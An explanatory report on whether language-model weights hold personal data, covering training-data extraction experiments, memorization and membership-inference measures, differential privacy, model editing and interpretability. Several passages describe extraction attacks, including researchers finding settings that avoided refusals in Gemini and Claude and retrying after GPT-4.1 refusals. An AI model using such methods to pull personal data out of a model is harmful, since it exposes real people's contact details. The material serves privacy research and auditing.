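The best evidence on extracting contact details comes from experiments with real ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older open models whose training data included the public emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers collected 315,000 outputs and checked every email address and phone number in them against the training text. They found 1,843 real email addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers.

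Given only a blank email header, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced an average of 374 real email addresses in 5,000 attempts. Prompts taken from the start of real training emails produced only slightly more, 413. Some of these addresses may be guesses, since many Enron addresses combined an employee's first and last names. Makhlouf and colleagues count them anyway, because even a correct guess exposes a real person's address.

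Most of the addresses the models produced were not real. GPT-J generated about 4,963 different addresses per run with the blank header, and only about one in 13 matched the training data. This resembles the EDPB's example of an attacker who infers many salaries but cannot tell which one is right. An email address is easier to check than a salary, though, because the attacker can send a message to it.

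The blank header also produces whatever addresses the model happens to give, so it doesn't show that someone who knows Mia's name could get her number. It does show that the model exposes somebody's data, which matters because the EDPB's test covers every person in the training data.

Two other teams tried to extract particular people's personal information. Nazare and colleagues gave seven open models the 200 tokens just before a real email address, phone number or Twitter handle on a web page. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave three multilingual models the 100 tokens before the personal information, in 32 languages, and also tried prompts built around the person's name. The table shows results for the model that exposed the most email addresses in each test that used real preceding text, and for the largest model in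 the test that used names.

| Experiment | What the prompt supplied | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazare and colleagues, GPT-J | 200 tokens of the real page | 15% of 4,695 | 17% of 3,000 |
| Luo and colleagues, mGPT 13B | 100 tokens of the real page | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Luo and colleagues, mGPT 13B | A prompt built around the person's name | 0.06% | under 0.01% |

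The results in the first two rows differ widely, and the experiments differ in so many ways (models, web pages, languages, prompt lengths) that no single cause stands out. Luo and colleagues argue that much of what others call memorization is guesswork. In their own successful cases, the prompt usually contained much of the answer, such as a name that also formed the email address, or a phone number that differed from the fax number by a digit or two. When they excluded such prompts, recovery fell almost to zero.

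Their explanation probably doesn't account for all of the GPT-J result. Nazare and colleagues also tried prompts that reworded the original page without changing its meaning, and recovered only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. If the models had mainly been guessing from the names on the page, rewording should have made less difference.

The last row is the most relevant to Mia, because a stranger who wants her number is likely to start with her name. Someone who has the 200 tokens before her number probably already has the web page that lists it, so a high rate in that test is better evidence of what the weights contain than of a practical threat to her. But the rates in the last row are not zero, and a large model may have trained on text about hundreds of millions of people.

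None of these three teams tested a current commercial chatbot, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Today's leading models are probably much larger, which tends to increase extraction, but their developers also do more to prevent it. The figures therefore cannot be scaled up to estimate how much could be extracted from those systems.

### What makes extraction easier or harder

Repetition in the training data has one of the clearest effects on extraction. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered three of the 1,806 Enron email addresses that appeared once, or about 0.2 percent, and 26.9 percent of those that appeared at least 50 times. The rate hardly changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, with the recovery rate rising from 1.4 percent for a single appearance to 26.3 percent for 46 or more.

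This fits Staufer's finding that models memorize more about people with a larger presence on the web, but details about little-known people can also be repeated many times. An address in an email signature appears again in every message and quoted reply. If Mia posted about her epilepsy once but signed 60 forum posts with her phone number, the number would be at much greater risk than the diagnosis. Developers can reduce repetition by removing duplicate documents before training, but that might not catch a signature at the end of 60 different posts.

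Extraction also increases with *model size*. The Pythia models allow a direct comparison because their developers trained them on the same data in the same order. When prompted with the blank email header, the version with 160 million parameters produced six real addresses per run. The version with 1.4 billion, about nine times as large, produced 263, about 40 times as many. Books show the same trend. Cooper and colleagues could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 4,324 from the 70-billion version, counting near matches.

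Models of similar size can differ widely in how much they memorize. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen 2.5 72B memorized about 6 percent, so an authority could not infer much about one company's model from tests on another's.

A longer prompt can extract text that a shorter one misses. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens of real text, and nearly 80 percent with 800 tokens. The gains eventually level off, and some passages were never extracted.

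The exact wording of the prompt matters more than its language. When Nazare and colleagues translated their English prompts faithfully into French, German, Italian and Spanish, multilingual models still produced up to 69 percent as many email addresses as they did in English. Rewording the English prompts reduced the number more than translating them did. A developer that tests only in English, or filters only English requests, could therefore miss leaks in other languages.

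*Filters and safety training* make extraction harder without removing anything from the weights. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a safeguard against reciting copyrighted works sometimes stopped Gemini from returning text, and Claude refused when the researchers asked for too much at once. The researchers found settings that avoided most of these blocks. GPT-4.1 resisted extraction longest, but even it might refuse a request and later comply with an identical one.

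Such measures still count under the EDPB's test, but the test is harder for a provider to meet when it has many users. If an output appears once in 1,000 attempts and a million people enter the same prompt, about 1,000 of them will see it.

### Why a failed attempt is only a lower bound

A tester may fail to extract a passage because the model did not memorize it, or because the tester used the wrong prompt, stopped too early or set too strict a standard for a match. The total that researchers extract is therefore a minimum estimate of how much the model memorized.

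A tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing an output that appears in 1 percent of attempts. Ten attempts would miss that output about 90 percent of the time, so a tester who sees nothing after ten has learned very little.

Refusals can hide even more memorized text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but when Ahmed and colleagues started again from the openings of later chapters and retried after refusals, they found memorized text that their first procedure had missed.

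The standard yes-or-no test also overlooks passages that a model has almost memorized, where it may rank the correct token first at all but a few positions. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) estimates that this test leaves about 90 percent of partly memorized text unexplored.

Some memorized text may be practically impossible to extract by sampling. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from books in its training data with those it assigned to similar text outside that data. For some books, a 50-token passage could be identified as memorized even if its probability was only 1 in 10²¹. Even a passage 10 times as likely would take more than 3,000 years to appear, on average, at a billion attempts per second.

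They therefore propose calling text "extractable" only if the evidence shows that the model memorized it and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. This separates whether the weights retain a passage from whether anyone could extract it, and both questions matter in the legal dispute. Someone who has the weights and already knows the passage can measure its probability, even when that probability is too small for someone who doesn't know the passage to find it by sampling.

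A developer can also use this calculation to test its own model more thoroughly than an outsider could. If Mia's number is in its training data, the developer can calculate exactly how likely the model is to produce that number after a given prompt, without sampling. The result holds only for that prompt and those settings. The developer can repeat the calculation for thousands of prompts, in several languages and with different amounts of context, but not for every prompt that someone might use.

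## How can memorization be told apart from general learning?

If a language model correctly gives the email address of Mia Müller, a vet in Husum, it may have memorized the address or guessed it from her name and her practice's web domain. Luo and colleagues found that the largest model they tested could make such guesses whether or not the addresses were in its training data.

Researchers separate the two explanations by measuring counterfactual memorization, the gap between models trained with and without a record. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the difference as follows:

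mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here x is one training document, S is a random selection from the whole collection, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is the model's score on x, which is the share of x's tokens it predicts correctly from the text before them. E is the average over many selections and training runs. The first term is the average score of models trained with x, and the second is the average score of models trained without it. The EDPB's draft test makes a similar comparison, but removes everything about a person rather than one document.

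Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. In a made-up example, one document is Mia's German forum post about her epilepsy, which has 40 tokens. The models trained on the post correctly predict 30 tokens on average (75 percent), and the others predict 14 (35 percent). The post's memorization score is the difference, 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. Models can predict about 14 tokens from general knowledge of German, and the 16 additional tokens depend on training on the post.

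In the experiment, a news report printed in capital letters scored 0.65, a story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and an automated article about stock options, one of many nearly identical articles, scored 0.04. In the news collection, 85 percent of documents scored 0.2 or lower. These models had only 112 million parameters and made 60 passes through their training data, far more than is usual for large models, so the scores don't apply to a commercial chatbot.

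### When other copies remain

The documents with many near-copies had low scores, although repetition makes text easier to extract, because the models trained without one copy were still trained on the others. If Mia's phone number appears in 60 forum posts, models trained without one of those posts will predict the number as well as models trained with it. The post's score will be close to zero even if every model has memorized the number. A low score for one document is therefore poor evidence that the weights don't hold the information in it.

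Deleting every copy of a passage from training data is difficult. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that their models could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the passages. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

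They found near-copies in the data for each of the leftover passages they looked up. So the models had usually learned the passage from a slightly different version rather than composing it from a general knowledge of English. Under the strictest filter, though, most of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. In another experiment, models learned to complete a new text exactly after training only on damaged versions of it, some with half of the tokens replaced at random. So even if a developer searches its data for Mia's exact words and finds nothing, the information may still have been there.

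### Cheaper comparisons

Comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it is usually not enough to measure the document's effect, because chance differences between training runs are larger. Zhang and colleagues needed somewhere between 96 and 192 models before their rankings of documents became stable. Nobody could train that many versions of a large commercial model, so researchers have looked for approximations.

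*TRAP* (2026) describes a version of the test that compares two models trained on random parts of the data. The difference between their scores is correct on average but noisy for any single record. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the second model by comparing the score on the tested string with the score on unseen strings that are about as common. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) saves money by combining several experiments in one training run, including one that removes 1,000 memorized passages.

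*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) avoids retraining by comparing how likely a continuation is after its own prompt with how likely it is after many unrelated prompts. After "The murder was committed by", a model may well produce "John Doe", but that name is also common elsewhere, so producing it is not enough to show memorization. Mia's phone number would be very unlikely after unrelated prompts, so a high probability after her name would count as memorization.

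By this measure, 55 to 90 percent of the passages that earlier tests would have called memorized were common text in the two families of models tested. The extraction figures for general text therefore need a serious correction. This does not mean that most extracted phone numbers are guesses, since a phone number is not a common phrase. The measure is only a rough substitute for retraining. Its correlation with counterfactual memorization was 0.71 in a check on 50 phrases in a small model.

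Researchers can also test for memorization by adding known texts to the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair received the same web text, but one also received extra texts, including made-up biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. When a biography had appeared 16 times, one 8-billion-parameter model could pick the right detail about the person from a list almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

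The same number of copies had less effect in a larger training collection. When the researchers added the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. But when a biography appeared many times, the larger model was better at answering from the name alone if the copies were worded differently. Several differently worded pages about Mia might therefore expose her more than the same page copied several times.

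Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most realistic comparison in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, almost exactly, but inserted several thousand documents. They chose each one by coin flip from a pair of similar documents. The published model served as the version without the inserted documents.

Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2 percent more likely on average. But tokens in scientific papers that neither model was trained on became about 4.3 percent more likely, because most of the inserted text came from similar papers and the new model had become better at predicting such papers in general. A simple subtraction would have counted this improvement as memorization. A developer that removes many people's records at once to reduce retraining would also need a control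 group of comparable people whose data neither model was trained on.

Banaei and colleagues then trained both models further to turn them into chatbots. About 89 percent of the average effect remained.

### How much fits into the weights

A different approach is to measure the most a model can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so took 11 bits to specify, which made each sequence 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They calculated how many bits it would still take to write down the sequences with the model's help, and counted the rest as stored in the model.

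The models memorized small collections completely. As the collections grew, the total amount memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

This is a large extrapolation, since the models in the random-sequence test had at most 20 million parameters. The result also depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 in its small models. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

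Even so, a model could not store all its training text under any plausible estimate of its capacity. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, more than 16,000 times the model's estimated capacity of 3.6 gigabytes. (Morris and colleagues give 7 terabytes, but that is about half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed text.) The model can store about one five-hundredth of a bit per token.

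As with GPT-3's compression ratio, this average does not limit what the model holds about particular people. A nine-digit phone number takes about 30 bits, and another 30 can identify its owner among a billion people. One percent of 3.6 gigabytes could therefore hold almost 5 million phone numbers with their owners. At 0.78 bits per parameter, one percent of the model's capacity could still hold about a million.

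Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, and their results give some support to HmbBfDI's position. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. Models trained on the largest collections completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so generalization could explain all the successful extraction.

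However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, which developers of large models do only imperfectly. Their result also describes typical passages, and some texts are memorized far more than that. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, trained on far more text than it could store, yet it memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. The experiment makes it more likely that Mia's single forum post left nothing a stranger could recover, but it gives little evidence about whether a stranger could recover a phone number she posted 60 times.

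### Was this record in the training data?

The simplest method of membership inference assumes that models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. A tester measures the probability the model gives a passage and, if it is above a cutoff, treats the passage as training data. But models also give high probabilities to predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, whether or not they were trained on it.

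Stronger methods use reference models. In LiRA, one of the strongest, the tester trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Counterfactual memorization measures the effect of including a record in training, whereas the tester here looks for that effect to infer whether the record was included.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that a random training record gets a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Several earlier papers reported about 0.8 on large models, but they compared documents from before training ended with newer ones. Later work showed that a program could tell such documents apart without using the model.

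In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the training documents at random. They trained more than 4,000 reference models. The table compares their results with those of two other teams that also controlled which texts were used for training.

| Experiment | Reference models | Exposure to the text | AUC |
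|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues, 10 million to 1 billion parameters | 128 | One pass | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Hayes and colleagues, 140 million parameters | 128 | Ten passes | 0.80 |
| Banaei and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | None | Once | At most 0.57 |
| Banaei and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | One, nearly identical | Once | 0.77 |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, biographies | None | Once | 0.52 to 0.57 |
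| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, biographies | None | 64 times | Over 0.99 |

Even an AUC of 0.77 is of little use for a single document. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 percent of outside documents, Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. If a tester checked 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Separate cutoffs for each type of document raised the share caught to 16.5 percent, and a refined score raised it to 31.4 percent. But an outsider would rarely have such a close reference model.

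Repetition and larger samples help much more. The same test identified 79 percent of papers that the model had seen eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. For documents seen once, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a whole collection 80 percent of the time. Showing that a developer used a forum is therefore much easier than showing that it used one of Mia's posts, provided the tester has similar posts that the developer did not use.

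Morris and colleagues predict that the simple cutoff method will do no better than chance on an average record once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### A trace is not the content

A successful membership test shows that a record affected the weights, but not that anyone could recover it from them. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 records that their test most strongly identified as training data, and found that 713 of them were. They calculated that extracting even the easiest of these records by prompting with its first 50 tokens would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

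The size of the effect explains this. If each token of a long document becomes 2.2 percent more likely, the small changes add up over hundreds of tokens, and a tester with a good reference model may notice them. A phone number might have only four tokens. The same change would raise its probability by about 9 percent, for example from 1 in a billion to 1.09 in a billion, which wouldn't help anyone find the number. An effect of that size may be detectable statistically without making the text recoverable. Because the effect varies widely between documents, a small average doesn't rule out that a model has memorized a particular one.

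Models also sometimes complete passages that their developers had deleted from the training data. Completion tests and membership inference therefore measure different things, though this does not settle whether membership inference is sound proof in a dispute.

### Limiting what any record can do

Instead of measuring memorization afterward, a developer can limit it during training with differential privacy. The usual definition adds a small allowance, δ, to the limit that ε sets. It applies to any two collections, D and D′, that differ in one record, and to any set O of possible results:

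Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

To enforce this, the training program limits how much each record can change the weights at each step and adds random noise to the combined adjustment.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model of the same name, with 1 billion parameters, trained in this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about 1 in 9 billion. This directly limits counterfactual memorization, because including an example in training can make an output at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, plus δ. If models trained without Mia's phone number would produce it once in a billion attempts on average, models trained with it can produce it at most about 7.5 times in a billion. If they would answer "epilepsy" 1 percent of the time without her post, they can do so at most 7.4 percent of the time with it, so a jump to 45 percent would be impossible.

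For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the ceiling multiplies with each additional copy. Google's sampling could repeat a document up to seven times, which would raise the ceiling for the phone number from 7.5 in a billion to about 1 in 800. With 60 copies, there is effectively no ceiling, so the guarantee would no longer protect the number, although the model still might not memorize it.

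Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages, prompting it with 50 tokens from each and checking whether the next 50 matched exactly or nearly. It found no matches, whereas earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all reproduced some passages. Google adds in a footnote that by "contains" it does not mean that a model holds a copy of its training data, but this denies only that the model holds a readable copy.

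The protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma answered 11 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40 percent for the similarly sized Gemma 3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, it scored 39 percent, compared with 61 percent for Gemma 3. Google compares VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's older design.

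### Why rare facts are hard to give up

Vitaly Feldman's theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) helps explain this cost. Real data usually has a long tail, meaning many unusual cases that each appear only once or a few times. *SoK* (2023), a review of the research, points out that during training, a rare but useful example looks the same as a mistake. A program that ignores all one-off examples avoids learning the mistakes, but it also fails whenever one of the rare cases comes up again.

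Suppose a program learns to diagnose animals from past records, and 10 percent of future patients will have conditions that appear only once in those records. If the program ignores single examples, it will misdiagnose most of these patients. To come close to the best possible accuracy, it has to memorize the single examples, including some that are errors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a mathematical result to this effect. More recently, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argued that models can also combine memorized rare cases to handle new ones.

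The theory concerns examples that help with later cases, so it doesn't show that a useful model must memorize private details. Mia's phone number helps only with questions about that number, and a developer would lose almost nothing by removing it before training. But facts about little-known people are an extreme case of the long tail, because no general pattern predicts them. A model that can answer questions about such people must have memorized something about them, unless the answer comes from the prompt or a search.

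## What do researchers find inside the network?

Researchers use extraction attacks and retraining comparisons to study what goes into a model and what comes out. Interpretability researchers study the calculation in between. When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a new row of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers the model's activity. The activity changes with the prompt, but the weights stay the same. If a prompt contains only the name Mia Müller, and researchers can tell from the resulting activity that she is a vet, that information came from the weights, unless their measuring tool supplied it.

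### Can a probe read a fact off the activity?

The simplest such tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a prompt from the activity the prompt causes in the network. To find out whether a model holds people's occupations, a researcher could run 2,000 names through it, record the activity in one layer, and train a probe on 1,000 of the names and their occupations. If the probe then predicts the other 1,000 occupations much more accurately than chance, the activity may carry information about occupations.

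The method's weakness is that the researcher gives the probe the right answers during training. If the layer produces 4,096 numbers per name, even a simple probe that computes their weighted sum has about four adjustable numbers for each training name, so it can almost always match any list of labels, including random ones. Testing on new names rules out such memorization, but the probe may still have learned from the names themselves, for example that someone named Müller is more likely to work in Germany than someone named Rossi.

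Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain signals that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because their standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, and even some causal methods, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has had no training, so it holds no facts about anyone, but different names still produce different activity in it, which a probe can detect.

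A sound test therefore needs a control. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 60 percent of new people's occupations when applied to a trained model and 45 percent when applied to an untrained copy. Only the 15-point difference is evidence of what training left in the weights. Even a large difference would not show that the model uses that information to answer questions.

### Changing the calculation

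Researchers can test which parts of a model's calculation produce an answer by interfering with the calculation and checking how the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal activity. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one piece of the activity recorded in the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" goes back up, that piece helped to produce the answer.

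Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at a single point, the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

This could simply mean that the researchers had given the model the name back. To check, they blocked the feed-forward parts of the network. Each layer has one, which works on one token at a time, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens. With the feed-forward parts blocked, restoring activity in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring it in higher layers still did. So the feed-forward parts of the middle layers had to add something to the name, and what they add depends on their weights.

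Meng and colleagues then edited those weights. They treated a feed-forward weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. It takes in a row of numbers that represents the subject (the key, k) and returns another row that represents what the model recalls about it (the value, v). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they calculated the value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix so that it returns v\* for the Space Needle's key, k\*:

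Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C describes how keys vary across ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. Λ is proportional to the gap between the value the matrix should return and the one it returns now. The change follows a single pattern but generally alters numbers throughout the matrix, so even a fact that researchers insert on purpose isn't stored in a row of its own.

They tested the method on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when they reworded the prompt. This is an easier standard than getting the model to produce the false answer, which Nolte and colleagues' "Macron" edit failed to do on a reworded question. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, although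 the edit didn't mention vaccines. The edit did not make the model describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

A later version of the method can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). But each edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model produces after "The Space Needle is" does not change what it produces after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". So a model edited to stop giving Mia's phone number after her name might still give her name after the number.

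In these experiments, a small change to the weights altered what the model wrote about one man, in several wordings, but not what it wrote about a similar man. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights record only which word fragments tend to follow which. The edits show that weights can hold an association between a person and a fact, but because the researchers inserted the false facts themselves, they don't show where or how training had stored the original association.

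### A fact's apparent location is a poor guide to editing

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts, tracing pointed to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing results.

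The tracing results and the success of edits were almost unrelated. On a scale where 100 percent means that the new answer became certain, edits at layer 6 scored 99 percent on average, and edits at every other layer tested except the last scored above 96 percent. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase facts instead of replacing them.

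Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They think causal tracing does show where the network's activity carries a fact during the calculation, which is a different question from where to edit the model.

This weakens an argument on each side of the dispute over weights. Nolte and colleagues' experiment cannot show where GPT-J stored "Trump", because a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored at the edited spot. But a model may still contain a fact that researchers cannot pin to one place. GPT-J completed all 652 statements correctly, and the answers were not in the prompts.

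A model may also hold a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two models on the same new facts, all worded as statements like "The capital of X is Y". One model had first practiced on other facts in five different forms, and the other only on statements. Both completed the new statements about equally well, but their performance differed sharply when a prompt took another form, such as "The capital of X:". The researchers could bring out a fact the model had already learned, or block it, by changing the model's internal activity just before the answer. This suggests that someone with the weights can sometimes get information that no chatbot user would see.

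### From features to answers

Causal tracing starts from a fact that the researcher already has in mind. Another approach is to take a model's activity apart and see what turns up. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity in the model's middle layer as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary:

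x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activity at one token and b is a constant. Each d is a pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at that token. Training penalizes both inaccurate sums and the use of many features at once. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any one token.

One feature was most active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had built the dictionary from text alone. The chatbot experiment that HmbBfDI cites used this feature. Other features responded to famous people.

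A feature for a person does not necessarily contain facts about that person. A Trump feature may only mark a text as being about Trump, and his date of birth would have to come from later weights that respond to the feature. If the prompt contains his name, the feature might only be responding to the name. A feature that also responds to a photograph of him, or to a description that omits his name, is better evidence of stored information, because the model could have learned to connect these with Trump only in training.

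Failing to find a feature for something is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activity, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In the largest dictionary, the researchers classed about 65 percent of the features as dead because they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature for a vet in Husum who appears on a few web pages would almost certainly be inactive in a sample of that size, so the researchers would have counted it as dead too.

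Researchers can also trace a circuit, the path by which some features activate others until the model produces an answer. In 2025, Anthropic used this method to study how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles familiar and unfamiliar names. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The researchers traced the refusal to features that are active by default and found that features for familiar names suppress them. When they artificially activated the familiar-name features while the model processed the question about Batkin, it made up an answer.

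So a model can have a signal that a name is familiar without any correct information about the person. If Mia's name set off that signal, it would suggest that her name, or one like it, was in the training data, but it would not show that the weights held her diagnosis. The experiment also gives a mechanical explanation for some confident falsehoods about real people, because a name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model has no answer.

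### Does each neuron have one job?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a network's neurons seemed too hard to interpret. A neuron is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer that outputs a single number. In an earlier study, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to unrelated things. If so, examining a single neuron reveals little about what a model holds.

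In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

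His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) later tested a different Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron outputs each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had an AI system write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish with 95 percent accuracy between passages that a neuron responds to and random text. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

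inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, so following a single answer through a large model may still mean following a great many neurons. Whether any of this applies to the unpublished designs of commercial models is unknown, as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out.

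Anthropic has since published work closer to Cammarata's view than to its own 2023 view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, one neuron promotes the same word, "John", for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel.

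That neuron has a single function by this measure, but it doesn't store a fact about anyone. The model's representation of the fact that John wrote the Gospel depends on which other neurons are active with it. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be read.

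A model has far fewer neurons than there are people in its training text, so almost certainly no neuron represents only Mia. As with tokens, any information about her would be in the combination, here the connections between neurons that also help represent vets, northern German towns and illnesses.

The outcome of this dispute therefore matters more for how easily an expert could show that a model holds a fact than for whether the model holds it. Sparse autoencoders add a second trained network, which can introduce its own errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through plain neurons can be as compact as circuits traced through an autoencoder's features. If this holds for commercial models, an expert could use only the model's own parts to show how it reached an answer.

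### Separating recitation from reasoning

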